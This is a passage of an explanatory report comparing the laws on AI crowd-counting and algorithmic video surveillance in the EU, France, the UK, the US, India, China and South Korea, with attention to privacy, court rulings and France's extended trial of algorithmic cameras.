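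The Commission's 2025 guidelines on practices banned by the AI Act exclude sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as headscarves or crosses, from biometric categorisation. They also limit the ban on inferring religion through biometric categorisation to systems that categorise people individually, so labelling a whole group without looking at its members is not covered. A city could therefore count headscarves outside a mosque without breaching the ban. The GDPR offers more protection because the software would still analyse images of identifiable people, which could reveal their religion.

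It is also unclear whether a system that counts men and women separately is high-risk. The high-risk list refers to "sensitive or protected" characteristics, and EU law protects people from discrimination based on sex and age. But the AI Act's explanatory notes refer only to the GDPR's sensitive categories, which include neither sex nor age. Under the EDPB's guidelines, software that estimates sex or age without creating templates to recognise anyone does not process biometric data as the GDPR defines it.

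The AI Act distinguishes between detecting a movement and inferring an emotion from it. Software that detects people running from a square would not normally count as emotion recognition, but software that analyses their faces or posture to decide which of them are panicking would. If an EU station estimated passengers' emotions, as Network Rail tried at its ticket gates, the system would be high-risk but legal under the AI Act, while using it on the station's staff would generally be banned.

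The rules are strictest for live identification by police, which is banned with some exceptions. In *The evolution of surveillance technology* (Walker, 2025), Ádám Remport of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argues that none of these exceptions would allow Hungary to use facial recognition for petty offences. The European Commission was investigating the Hungarian law at the time. Police who used only crowd totals against a march would fall well outside the ban.

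### Which rules already apply?

The bans in the table have applied since February 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties for systems on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics and law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

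The amendments did not make counting high-risk, and IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes the AI Act's overall structure as intact. The amendments also banned explicit deepfakes and similar material, but these bans do not cover cameras that count people. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which the bans apply.

An operator that installs emotion recognition today does not yet have to meet the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. Since August 2026, however, it has had to tell people that the system is analysing them, except in some law enforcement uses. The GDPR already applies in full.

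### Where the rules fall short

The GDPR and the AI Act mainly protect people who could be identified, but crowd totals can harm people without identifying them. Suppose a station counts passengers to manage its platforms, and the police ask for the totals from every day when there was a demonstration. If the totals are truly anonymous, the GDPR does not restrict the transfer, and the AI Act has no rule about it. But if the station had planned from the start to film passengers for the police, it would have needed a legal basis for that purpose and would have had to tell people about it.

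An operator therefore has good reason to reduce its data to totals quickly, which generally helps privacy. But data protection law then no longer restricts what the totals are used for. Arguments for group privacy are largely a response to this gap, and neither data protection law nor the AI Act gives a crowd rights of its own.

People who want to complain together have few options. Under the GDPR, an organisation can act for individuals who authorise it, but without their authorisation only if national law allows it. EU rules on collective lawsuits protect consumers against businesses, so they might help metro passengers who have bought tickets, but probably not people marching down a public street. Individuals can claim compensation for a breach only if they show that it harmed them. Someone whose image was deleted within a second may not even be able to show that she was filmed.

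In practice people depend on the regulator, which may find out about a system by chance. The Milan case began with a newspaper article and the Enschede case with one resident's complaint. The complaint reached the Dutch authority in July 2018, and the final ruling came eight years later, more than six years after the city had switched the sensors off. In Trento, the city council was still facing a written question in 2025 about how the city had carried out the decision against it and who was responsible (Comune di Trento, *Attuazione del provvedimento del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2025).

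Mario Di Carlo, a lawyer whom Walker interviewed, called the AI Act "widely insufficient to deal with AI surveillance" and said that the GDPR remained the main way of regulating it. That makes regulation depend heavily on impact assessments, which are written by the same operators that want to use the cameras. An operator has to consult the regulator only if it concludes that a high risk remains, and the GDPR does not require it to publish the assessment. The operator should ask the public for their views "where appropriate", but it largely decides for itself when that is.

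The AI Act will require some operators of high-risk systems, including public bodies, to assess the effects on fundamental rights, but plain counting is usually exempt, and operators would write the assessments themselves. Whether a system is classified as high-risk also depends on the purpose its supplier states, so a supplier can sell software for counting even if it is capable of more. However, an operator that puts the software to a high-risk use can take on the supplier's legal duties.

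A simple improvement would be to require operators to send the regulator a dated copy of their assessment before switching on the cameras, and to publish a version without security details. Milan's agency could then have proved when it wrote its assessment, and residents could have compared the published version with the sign on the street.

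## What has France's special law on algorithmic cameras allowed?

In 2022 French police had no legal basis for using software that checks camera images for signs of danger. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023, which parliament passed for the Paris Olympics, allowed a trial of such software at large sporting, recreational and cultural events until 31 March 2025. The software could send alerts about crowd density, among other things. Parliament has since extended the trial to the end of 2030 and widened it to other kinds of event and to places at permanent risk, although nobody has shown that the first trial worked.

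### What article 10 permits

The 2023 law allowed software to analyse images from existing public cameras and from drones at an event, around it, and on the public transport serving it. The event had to face a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people because of its size or circumstances, and a risk to property alone was not enough.

Prefects, who represent the state in each department, have applied this test broadly. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) mentions authorisations for Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. A packed concert can become dangerous, so these are not obvious abuses, but they show that the law was not only for the Olympics.

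The software may look only for events that the government has defined in advance. A decree of August 2023 lists eight: excessive crowd density, crowd movement, abandoned objects, weapons, fires, a person on the ground after a fall, a person or vehicle going against the normal flow, and a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive area.

Crowd density is probably the least intrusive item on that list, because the software can measure it without singling anyone out. To detect someone walking the wrong way, the software has to pick out an individual and judge what they are doing. But the law applies the same safeguards to all eight items, so most of the French debate treats crowd counting and behaviour detection as one technology.

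Under the law's main safeguards, the software may not use biometric identification, biometric data or facial recognition, or automatically link its results with other databases. It can only alert staff that one of the listed events may be happening. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual, and staff must stay in control of the system throughout.

These rules go well beyond what the GDPR requires of an ordinary people counter. But they apply to the analysis software, not the cameras, which keep recording. Investigators can still ask for the video under other laws.

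A prefect must authorise each use of the software, and may do so only if the use is proportionate. The authorisation must give reasons and state the event, the area covered and how long the analysis will last. The 2023 law limited this period to a month, renewable if the risk continued. In Paris, however, the prefect of police makes the decision, and the prefect's own officers were among the software's users. A more independent authority would be better placed to refuse.

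The operator must tell the public beforehand that software is analysing the images, unless the circumstances prevent it or the notice would defeat the purpose. The second exception is hard to justify for density alerts, since knowing about a crowd count doesn't help anyone evade it.

The law also required the government to report the results to parliament, which is why an evaluation committee exists. It required representative training data and a software design that helps find and prevent bias, but without published error rates for different groups, the public can't tell whether the software complied.

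### Why the Constitutional Council upheld it

A group of deputies challenged article 10 before it took effect. In a supporting submission published by La Quadrature du Net (2023), civil liberties groups argued that the article was unconstitutional and explained the technology to the judges. On 17 May 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel, the court that reviews French laws, upheld the article in decision 2023-850 DC.

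The Council accepted an important part of the critics' case, on reasoning close to the obscurity argument. Adding software does not change how cameras collect images, but the Council recognised that analysing all the images automatically greatly increases the amount and precision of the information they can provide. It therefore held that permission to film is not enough and that the analysis needs its own safeguards.

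The Council then found the safeguards sufficient. Preventing threats to public order is a legitimate constitutional aim, and parliament had confined the software to events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. Prefects had to justify each authorisation and limit its length. The Council also relied on the bans on biometric data and on links with other databases, and on the requirement of human control.

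The law allowed a prefect to end an authorisation once the reasons for it no longer applied, and the Council interpreted this as a duty to end it immediately. The 2026 version of the law requires the authorisation to be suspended in that case.

The ruling is a limited endorsement of the technology. The national trial had not begun, so the Council could judge only the rules, not whether the software made anyone safer. The Council also relied partly on the narrow range of events and the short authorisations, and parliament has since loosened both limits.

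### From March 2025 to December 2030

| Date | Decision | End of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Law on the 2024 Olympics creates the trial | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Constitutional Council strikes down an extension | Already over |
| 20 March 2026 | Law on the 2030 Winter Games revives the trial | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | RIPOST law extends and widens it | 31 December 2030 |

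Parliament first tried to extend the trial into 2027 through a bill on security in public transport. The Constitution requires an amendment at first reading to have at least an indirect link to the bill it amends. The Constitutional Council found in decision 2025-878 DC that the extension had no such link (La Quadrature du Net, 2025).

Article 10 was about protecting events, and transport was only one of the places where it applied, even though the metro and railway operators were two of the four organisations in the trial. The ruling concerned procedure and did not decide whether a longer trial would violate privacy, so the government was free to propose one again in a more suitable bill.

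The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps included an extension of the law on algorithmic cameras. Véronique Riotton, who examined the bill for the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, supported the extension. She told the committee on 10 December 2025 that the evaluations had not allowed definitive conclusions, according to the Assemblée nationale's record of the meeting. She was also worried about timing, because preparations for the Paris Games had left too little time for the algorithmic cameras.

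The rushed calibration in Cannes had shown that her concern about preparation was reasonable. However, the law for the Winter Games set the trial's new end date at 31 December 2027, about two years before the Games take place in February 2030. In its report on the bill, also published by the Assemblée nationale, the committee warned that lessons from 2024 would not transfer fully to 2030.

The next extension came within months, in article 19 of a wide-ranging security bill known by its French acronym, RIPOST, which also dealt with illegal raves and dangerous driving. The article moved the end of the trial to December 2030. In June 2026, Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026) cited the evaluations in *Amendement N°CL318*, which proposed deleting the article on behalf of the Socialist group. The law committee agreed. The government asked the full Assembly to put the article back, and deputies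 debated it on 10 July and restored it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral, 1re séance du vendredi 10 juillet 2026*, 2026).

The Constitutional Council ruled on the law on 14 August, in decision 2026-915 DC. It upheld most of the law but struck down several parts, RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reported. One of those parts would have let police officers use pseudonyms more widely, but the Council found its scope too imprecise, according to Boursorama's *Tous les policiers et gendarmes sous pseudonyme?* (2026). The extension for algorithmic cameras remains in the published law as article 50.

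### What changed in 2026

The 2023 law allowed use of the software only to protect certain events. The text that the Assemblée nationale (2026) put to the vote on 21 July allows its use to prevent terrorism or serious harm to people, whether or not there is an event, which makes it possible to monitor places all year round.

The text covers two groups. The first still includes sporting, recreational and cultural events but adds other "events" that face the same risks because of their size or circumstances. The second consists of buildings and places open to the public that face those risks permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister sets the list of these places, and the software may also cover the area around them.

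The government explained in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026) that it wanted to include political events, such as an international summit, and places such as tourist sites. It said that the purposes would not change, and that more frequent testing in more varied settings would provide more evidence for the final evaluation.

The length of an authorisation now depends on what the cameras cover. The July text sets these limits:

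| What the software monitors | Longest single authorisation |
|---|---|
| An event, its surroundings and the transport serving it | One month, renewable |
| A listed place at risk because of exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| A listed place at permanent risk | As long as the permit for the cameras themselves |
| Images from drones and other aircraft | As long as the permit for the aerial filming |

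La Quadrature du Net says the new law allows the software for three months at a time, for as long as the threat lasts. In the July text, the three-month limit applies only to exceptional circumstances. A French camera permit normally lasts five years, so the prefect could authorise the software once at a permanently exposed place and not need to reconsider before the trial ends. Under either description, the software could run at a listed place almost continuously until the end of 2030.

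The duty to suspend an authorisation also has less effect at these places. A prefect can easily tell when a concert is over, but a station or monument that the minister has classed as permanently at risk will presumably keep that status until the minister changes the list.

The rules on who acts on the alerts have also become vaguer. The 2023 law named the police, the gendarmerie, the fire and rescue services, municipal police and the security services of the two transport operators. The July text refers only to "competent" security services. Keeping the fire and rescue services on the list would have been better for density alerts, because people in a crush need medical help at least as much as policing.

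La Quadrature du Net pointed out in September 2026 that the minister's list of places was still unknown and could affect any French town. Much of the law's practical effect depends on that list. If it covered a dozen very busy stations, the law would modestly extend the Olympic trial, but if it covered every large square and shopping centre in the country, the cameras would be close to general use.

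Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's camp, proposed an amendment to legalise software that analyses customers' movements in supermarkets, but the joint committee of the two houses of Parliament dropped it.

### Are demonstrations covered?

The French word *manifestation* can mean a festival or a street protest. The 2023 law covered only sporting, recreational or cultural *manifestations*, which excluded political marches. The July 2026 text neither mentions demonstrations nor excludes them.

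A prefect could argue that a march of 200,000 people is an "event" that faces serious risks because of its size. The ordinary meaning of "event" and the government's explanation, which expressly mentions political events, both support this. A crush is also a danger in a crowd that large.

The opposite argument is that the government's example was a summit, where the state protects foreign leaders, and that parliament should say clearly if it wants software to analyse protests. A court might well prefer this narrower reading because freedom of assembly is at stake. But organisers would probably get a ruling only after a prefect had authorised the software, and perhaps after the march.

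Left-wing deputies proposed an amendment, published by the Assemblée nationale, that would have banned the software at political, trade union or activist gatherings, but the July text contains no such ban. The amendment would also have required the government to publish a yearly report on how many authorisations prefects had granted, for which events, for how long and with what results.

If the minister puts a square where Parisians often protest on the list of permanently exposed places, the authorisation covers the square whatever is happening there. The software would analyse a march that crosses it even if a court held that marches are not "events", since nothing in the text requires the operator to switch the software off.

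Although the software could not lawfully recognise the marchers, it could alert the police when the crowd became dense or suddenly changed direction, which could help them relieve the pressure or break up the march sooner. Parliament left prefects to decide on its use at demonstrations, though it could have allowed density alerts there for crowd safety alone and banned the other seven functions.

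### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters and opponents draw opposite conclusions from the same evaluations. An amendment to restore the article, on the Assemblée nationale's website, calls the Olympic trial a positive result that demonstrated the software's operational value for large gatherings. This considerably overstates the value of density alerts, since RATP found only one of them operationally relevant during the Olympics. The claim is easier to defend for intrusions on railway tracks.

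Most RATP and SNCF staff also want to keep the software. The Senate's inquiry, led by Françoise Dumont and Marie-Pierre de La Gontrie, favoured a longer trial, and the government says its proposal to widen the trial came from the inquiry. The senators had a point, because a few weeks at the heavily policed Olympics were a poor test of whether the software helps on an ordinary day.

The evaluation committee found no sign of discrimination or deterrence, but it studied sports fans, concertgoers and passengers, so its findings can't be assumed to apply to political events.

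The CNIL has never opposed the software in principle. In its December 2022 opinion on the original bill, it called even a trial a turning point for the role of AI in public spaces. But it thought the safeguards followed its own recommendations, noting in particular that the trial would be limited in time and place. The ban on biometric data remains, but the limits on time and place are now much weaker than those in the bill the CNIL reviewed.

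In 2024 the national human rights commission (CNCDH) proposed giving the departmental video surveillance commission a veto over cameras. A veto seems more important now, because a single decision could cover a listed place for years.

La Quadrature du Net rejects the software altogether. It considers the software biometric because it has to analyse people's bodies to detect their behaviour. Deputies had a similar argument over body posture in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025). The objection has some force for a function that detects a person lying on the ground, though to count as biometric under the GDPR, the data would also have to allow someone to be uniquely identified. It is weak for a density map, which doesn't describe anyone's body.

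The group's other main objection is to what it calls a strategy of small steps. It argues that the state presents each extension as a limited experiment so that people get used to the software without a proper debate about whether they want it. The dates largely support this argument. Parliament planned a trial of under two years, but it is now due to end more than seven and a half years after the law began.

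Because the trial was temporary, opponents had two opportunities to contest it that a permanent law would not have given them. The Constitutional Council's 2025 ruling left the trial without a legal basis for almost a year, and a parliamentary committee voted to stop the latest extension.

### What can an extended trial prove?

There was a reasonable case for the March 2026 renewal, because the first trial was inconclusive and a second seemed likely to answer what it could not. Operators had been short of time in 2024, and some had set their density thresholds so high that the software could hardly send an alert.

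The RIPOST extension is harder to defend on these grounds. Parliament voted on it four months after the renewal and 17 months before the trial was due to end. The software had also had no legal basis for most of the previous year, so deputies can have had few new results to add to the earlier, inconclusive evidence.

More time will not show whether the cameras prevent crushes either, if the operators measure the same things. Suppose that, without the software, a serious crush would happen at the monitored places once every ten years on average. Even if the software made no difference, the chance of none in four and a half years would be e^(−0.45), or about 64%. The absence of a serious crush by 2030 would therefore be very weak evidence that the cameras had prevented one.

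Article 10 also did not define failure. The trial was extended after unclear results, and clear success would lead to a permanent law, so only a clear failure could end the software's use. But operators don't systematically check which dangerous situations the software missed, so they can hardly show that it clearly failed.

A wider trial could still produce useful evidence. The government is right that the software should be tested on ordinary weekdays and in different kinds of place. But operators could do this at a small number of stations for a few months and compare them with similar stations that don't have the software. Authorising it for years at every place on a ministerial list is closer to normal use than to a trial, and if every place exposed to risk has the software, there will be no similar places without it for comparison.

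The July text postpones the government's evaluation report from 2027 to 2030. La Quadrature du Net asks whether the committee that criticised the first trial will be reappointed, and which companies will supply the software. If the report appears only as the trial is ending, parliament will again have to decide in a hurry, and operators will have had years to build their routines around the alerts. Parliament would be in a much stronger position if the government now published the minister's list and the number of missed events that would lead it to switch off the density alerts.

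## What limits apply in the United Kingdom, the United States and Asia?

Outside France, crowd-counting software usually comes under laws written for something else, such as CCTV, police searches or personal data. Suppose a camera overlooks a city square. Software counts the people in each frame, deletes the frame within a second and sends the number and density to a police control room. A woman crosses the square on her way to a rally. Nobody recognises her, and the system keeps nothing about her. In Britain she could at least complain to a regulator. In most American cities she could do almost nothing. South Korean law expressly allows this kind of counting.

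### British data protection law and the camera code

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and that law applies to a council that runs the camera. Police who use personal data to prevent crime or protect public security follow separate rules in the Data Protection Act 2018. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces both. *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) stresses that data protection law covers all processing of personal information, whatever the technology. The regulator would therefore probably treat the brief analysis of the woman's image as processing, as its Italian counterpart did in Milan. British courts do not seem to have decided whether software that only counts people processes personal data.

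If she complains, the regulator can order the operator to change its practices, or fine it, but she is unlikely to get compensation. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users, the Supreme Court refused damages for loss of control over data without proof that each user had suffered harm or distress. The case concerned an older statute, but someone who never knew that software had counted her would also have trouble proving distress under the current statute.

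The surveillance camera code deals with cameras more directly, but it is weaker. The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 defines surveillance camera systems to include anything that processes CCTV images, which covers counting software. Police chiefs and councils in England and Wales must have regard to the code. The current version, the Home Office's *Amended Surveillance Camera Code of Practice* (2021), took effect in January 2022. Its first principle is that a system must have a specified purpose and meet a pressing need, so the chance that crowd figures for a square might be useful should not be enough.

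Breaking the code does not by itself make anyone liable, although a court can take the breach into account. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner encourages compliance but has no power to enforce it. Councils largely check their own compliance, using a guide called *Surveillance camera code of practice*, updated in August 2026. Railway operators are not on the Act's list, so Network Rail had no statutory duty to follow the code in its station trials.

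Scotland has its own CCTV framework, which dates from 2011. Liang (2026) reports in *Scotland’s biometrics commissioner calls for new public surveillance strategy* that the framework has not kept up with AI analysis of video.

### What does the Bridges judgment mean for a headcount?

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police for using live facial recognition in Cardiff on two days in 2017 and 2018. He won in the Court of Appeal. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the judges held that the interference with his right to private life lacked a sufficient basis in law. The force's policies left officers too free to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

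The woman in the square could try to use the same argument, but the comparison only partly helps her. The court gave four reasons why facial recognition differs from ordinary photographs and CCTV:

- The technology was new.
- It captured large numbers of people, almost all of whom were of no interest to the police.
- It used data that the law treats as sensitive.
- It processed the data automatically.

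Crowd counting also captures everyone, works automatically and is fairly new, but it does not use sensitive biometric data, which is probably the most important difference. The court also accepted that police may watch and photograph people in public under their ordinary powers, and that more intrusive measures need more precise rules. A count that deletes every frame is one of the less intrusive measures.

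Counting uses no watchlist, so officers could have too much discretion only over where to count. Suppose a force's policy lets any officer count people anywhere "for operational reasons", and officers regularly choose one mosque. A claimant could argue that this policy, like the South Wales one, sets no real limit on locations. The case would be harder to win if the police kept only totals than if they stored people's tracks.

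The court also refused to consider hypothetical future uses. Bridges's lawyers had asked it to imagine facial recognition connected to the country's whole CCTV network, but the judges said they had to examine the interference that had actually happened. The woman therefore could not win by showing that the police might later install facial recognition on the counting camera. She could challenge that use only after the police had installed it and she had found out.

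Bridges also won because the force had not properly checked whether its software was biased. British public authorities must consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes, ages and so on, whether or not anyone is identified. A council that bought a crowd counter without asking whether it misses children or wheelchair users might be open to a similar claim.

Police have since written more detailed policies, which are harder to challenge. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), London's Metropolitan Police defeated a challenge to the facial recognition policy it adopted in September 2024. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, points out that the case left significant questions unanswered because the claimants had framed it narrowly, around whether the policy was clear and foreseeable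 enough. A force that publishes where and why it counts crowds would presumably pass that test more easily than one that uses facial recognition.

### Would Britain's planned law cover crowd counting?

The UK government plans a new law on police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, but it probably won't cover plain counting. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) discussed three kinds of technology. Biometric tools match features such as faces. Inferential tools analyse someone's body and movements to work out what they are doing or feeling. Object recognition finds things such as bags, jackets and cars.

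A density map does none of this, but software sold for crowd monitoring often has other functions that would count as inferential technology. The consultation's examples include detecting someone who has collapsed. A police force could therefore use the same camera for density mapping and for detecting collapses, and the new law would regulate only the second use.

Some respondents wanted a wider law. JUSTICE (2026), a legal reform charity, proposed covering any policing tool that monitors or profiles individuals or groups, which would include crowd counting. That seems the better approach, provided that counting people carries lighter legal duties than facial recognition. The ICO supported covering inferential tools and cited a survey in which 40% of people were uncomfortable with predictions based on their behaviour. It also warned that a framework general enough to cover every future technology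 might add little to existing data protection law.

The government responded on 4 November 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework for police and other public bodies, with a new independent oversight body. In extreme cases, this body could seek a court injunction to stop a force using a technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That would be an improvement on a commissioner who can only advise. But EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) describes the proposal as applying to biometric systems in England and Wales, which would exclude density maps.

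Parliament might be able to add counting later. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, called the ability to add technologies essential in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), partly because video analytics will change what ordinary cameras can do. He also asked who would decide whether each use is acceptable and whether the new body would have enough money. The government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill when he wrote this on 17 November, so the bill's scope could still change. The Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026), opened eight days later, will examine how police use new technologies and gives critics another chance to raise the omission of counting.

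### Why does the US Constitution protect so little in public?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, so the woman would first have to show that counting her was a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have mainly asked whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. People generally have no such expectation about what they knowingly show to everyone, so the police don't need a warrant or any suspicion to observe it.

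Privacy statutes do not fill the gap. California's consumer privacy law, for example, gives people rights against businesses but not against the police or a city.

The Supreme Court made an exception for some long-term tracking in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records, containing 12,898 location points, for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect. The Court held by five votes to four that obtaining at least seven days of such records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant. The records let the government reconstruct someone's past movements cheaply and in detail, even if nobody suspected that person at the time.

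The majority said its ruling did not call ordinary tools such as security cameras into question. Even without that reservation, the ruling would not help a person whom software counted once. It becomes relevant if the operator stores records of people's movements and connects many cameras.

*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) comes closer to crowd monitoring, because the aerial images showed people only as dots, without recognisable faces. In 2020, a police contractor flew planes over Baltimore and photographed about 90% of the city once a second, for around 12 hours a day in good weather. The contractor kept the images for 45 days so that police could follow people to and from crime scenes.

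The police argued that this made the pictures anonymous. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed by eight votes to seven. A dot that leaves the same house most mornings is probably someone who lives there, and police could also compare the tracks with cameras on the ground. The court held that accessing the data was a search and that doing so without a warrant was unconstitutional.

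This is the best American precedent against the claim that a system is harmless because it does not identify anyone. But the ruling depended on long tracks across a whole city, while the count in the square ends when the woman leaves the camera's view. It binds federal courts in only five states, and the vote was close. It would be much more relevant to an operator that stored appearance templates and used them to follow people between hundreds of cameras.

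### Can someone sue because surveillance put them off?

The woman might instead rely on the First Amendment, which protects speech and assembly, and argue that the camera makes her afraid to attend rallies. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) makes that argument difficult. The US Army had been collecting information on civilian political activity, partly by sending agents to public meetings. The people who sued said that the programme's existence deterred them and others from speaking freely. The Supreme Court rejected their case by five votes to four because they had shown no specific present harm or threat of specific future harm.

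A person who stays at home because of a counting camera has an even weaker case, since the Army at least kept files about people. She also cannot easily create a harm she can sue over by spending money to avoid the camera. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers and journalists had paid to travel to avoid phone calls the government might intercept. The Supreme Court held that people could not gain the right to sue by paying to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending.

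Organisations sometimes have more success in court. In *Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) v. United States* (1989), another federal appeals court let churches sue after immigration agents secretly recorded services, because the churches said worshippers had stopped coming. A protest group could try the same argument if attendance fell after the city installed cameras. It would still have to link the fall to the cameras, which researchers have found hard to do.

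American courts therefore require much more of such a claimant than the European Court of Human Rights did of Nikolay Glukhin. The American rule prevents people from asking judges to supervise every government programme they dislike, but it may also mean that nobody can challenge a programme that deters people without singling anyone out.

### City ordinances and San Francisco's retreat

Some American cities have tried to fill the gap by requiring councils to vote on surveillance technology. San Francisco passed one of the best-known ordinances in 2019. It banned city departments from using facial recognition, but its definition of surveillance technology also covered tools that collect information capable of being associated with an individual or a group, so a counting camera over a protest could well qualify. Departments had to publish a policy for each technology and get the elected Board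 of Supervisors to approve it. People could also sue to enforce the ordinance.

The following year, during the protests after the murder of George Floyd, San Francisco police got live access to a business district's network of more than 300 cameras. Three activists sued under the ordinance, but a trial court ruled for the city in 2022. Later that year the board approved a temporary policy that let police watch private cameras live in some situations, including large events.

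Voters then loosened the ordinance itself in March 2024 by passing Proposition E, which lets police use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before they submit a policy to the board. Police could now start counting people in a square before the board has a policy to review. By the time it does, officers will have come to rely on the system, and the supervisors will be deciding whether to withdraw it rather than whether to approve it.

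Supporters of the measure had a reasonable complaint, because approvals could be slow and crime was a major worry in the city. A short deadline for the board's vote would have dealt with the delay while still requiring advance approval.

### Real-time crime centres

City rules are also hard to apply to real-time crime centres, where police combine live feeds that can include public cameras, number-plate readers, gunshot sensors and cameras owned by shops or schools. New York opened an early one in 2005, and many other cities have followed. One widely used platform is Fusus, which the police equipment company Axon bought in 2024.

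The counting software may therefore matter less to the woman in the square than anything else connected to the camera. A city can truthfully say that the counter deletes every frame while the same camera sends ordinary video to the crime centre, where officers can watch it, record it or analyse it with another program. In San Diego, police found video from streetlight cameras useful, though the city had introduced the cameras for other reasons.

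Pooling feeds also lets police avoid some legal limits. A shop owner can usually give police access voluntarily, without a warrant, and an ordinance that binds city departments may not apply to the shop. The Baltimore ruling suggests that a large enough pool could make some searches unconstitutional, since the judges considered what police could learn by combining sources. But no court has said how many cameras or hours would be too many, so police have little reason to stop adding feeds.

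### India

Indians have a constitutional right to privacy, which nine Supreme Court judges recognised unanimously in *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017). The state can interfere with it only under a law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 was meant to turn part of this right into practical rules, but it leaves the authorities wide discretion.

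Several provisions could take the count in the square outside the Act's main duties:

- The central government can exempt any state body completely, for reasons that include public order and the security of the state.
- Most duties do not apply to processing that is necessary to prevent or investigate crime.
- The Act does not apply to statistics, if the operator follows set standards and does not use the data for a decision about a specific person.
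- Operators need no consent to keep people safe during a disaster or a breakdown of public order.

India's exemption for statistics is especially generous to crowd counting. It excludes only decisions about a specific person, so police could arguably close a gate to everybody and still rely on it. In France, by contrast, an operator loses its special treatment for statistics if it uses the count to send staff to a crowded platform. Authorities at a festival like the Kumbh Mela could easily fit a density alarm into one of the Indian provisions.

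The Act's main duties also do not take effect until May 2027, because the government gave organisations 18 months to prepare when it issued the detailed rules in November 2025. A Data Protection Board, whose members the central government appoints, can impose fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but it cannot award compensation to the people affected.

The constitutional route may therefore be more useful. Indian courts often hear public interest petitions from people who have not been harmed personally, so a campaigner could ask a High Court which law authorises the cameras. This avoids the obstacle that *Laird v. Tatum* creates in the United States, although the court would still have to accept that merely counting people interferes with privacy.

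### China

China's State Council issued national regulations on public security video systems that took effect on 1 April 2025. They cover cameras that collect images in public places for safety reasons, so they would almost certainly apply to the camera in the square. The operator must put up a clear sign and register the system with the local police within 30 days of starting to use it. The regulations also ban cameras in places such as hotel rooms, dormitories and toilets.

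Chinese operators must keep video for at least 30 days and then delete what they no longer need, a rule that works against privacy-protecting crowd counters. A European regulator would praise a system that deletes each frame within a second, but a Chinese operator that deleted its only recording that quickly would probably break the rules. The retention period helps police investigate crimes, but it also leaves a month of searchable video of everyone who attended a gathering.

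China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires cameras in public places to be necessary for public security, and bars operators from using the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. This could stop a shopping centre from reusing safety footage for marketing. The law does little to restrain the police, because watching a protest easily counts as public security in China.

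People can complain to the authorities, and can sue an organisation that refuses a request about their data. Prosecutors can also bring cases on behalf of many people. But the police register the systems, use the video and enforce many of the rules, so there is no obvious independent body to hear a complaint about police counting a crowd.

### South Korea

South Korea is unusual because its rules explicitly cover counting people. The Personal Information Protection Act prohibits fixed cameras in public places except for listed purposes, such as preventing crime, keeping facilities safe and managing traffic. Since September 2023 it has also allowed cameras that do not store images, in cases that a government decree sets out. The decree's main example is processing images temporarily to produce statistics such as the number of visitors, their sex and age group.

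This gives operators a good reason to delete images at once, because doing so gives them a legal option they would otherwise lack. The decree's weakness is that it treats a headcount the same as an estimate of everyone's sex and age, although the estimate requires software to examine each person. A better decree would allow headcounts freely and require a separate justification for estimating sex and age.

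Seoul's crowd-density cameras, which the city announced after the Itaewon crush, can presumably rely on the safety purposes if they record video. In either case, a public body must first consult experts and residents, for example at a public hearing, and must put up a sign giving the purpose, the area covered and a contact. Staff can face up to three years in prison if they deliberately point the camera elsewhere, use it for a different purpose or record sound. This penalty deters function creep much more strongly than Britain's code does.

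The woman could not ask to be left out, because the Act removes the right to have processing suspended for these cameras. She could complain to the Personal Information Protection Commission, and qualified organisations that have tried collective mediation can ask a court to stop a violation.

Police filming of protests remains contested. In 2018 five of the nine Constitutional Court judges thought police had acted unconstitutionally when they filmed participants in a march, but the complaint failed because the court needs six votes to uphold one.

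### How do the systems compare?

The woman's best chance is often to challenge how the authority made its decision. She could point to a missing equality check in England or a missing policy in San Francisco, without proving that the camera recognised her. The table assumes the system produces only totals and keeps no images, except in China, where the operator has to keep them.

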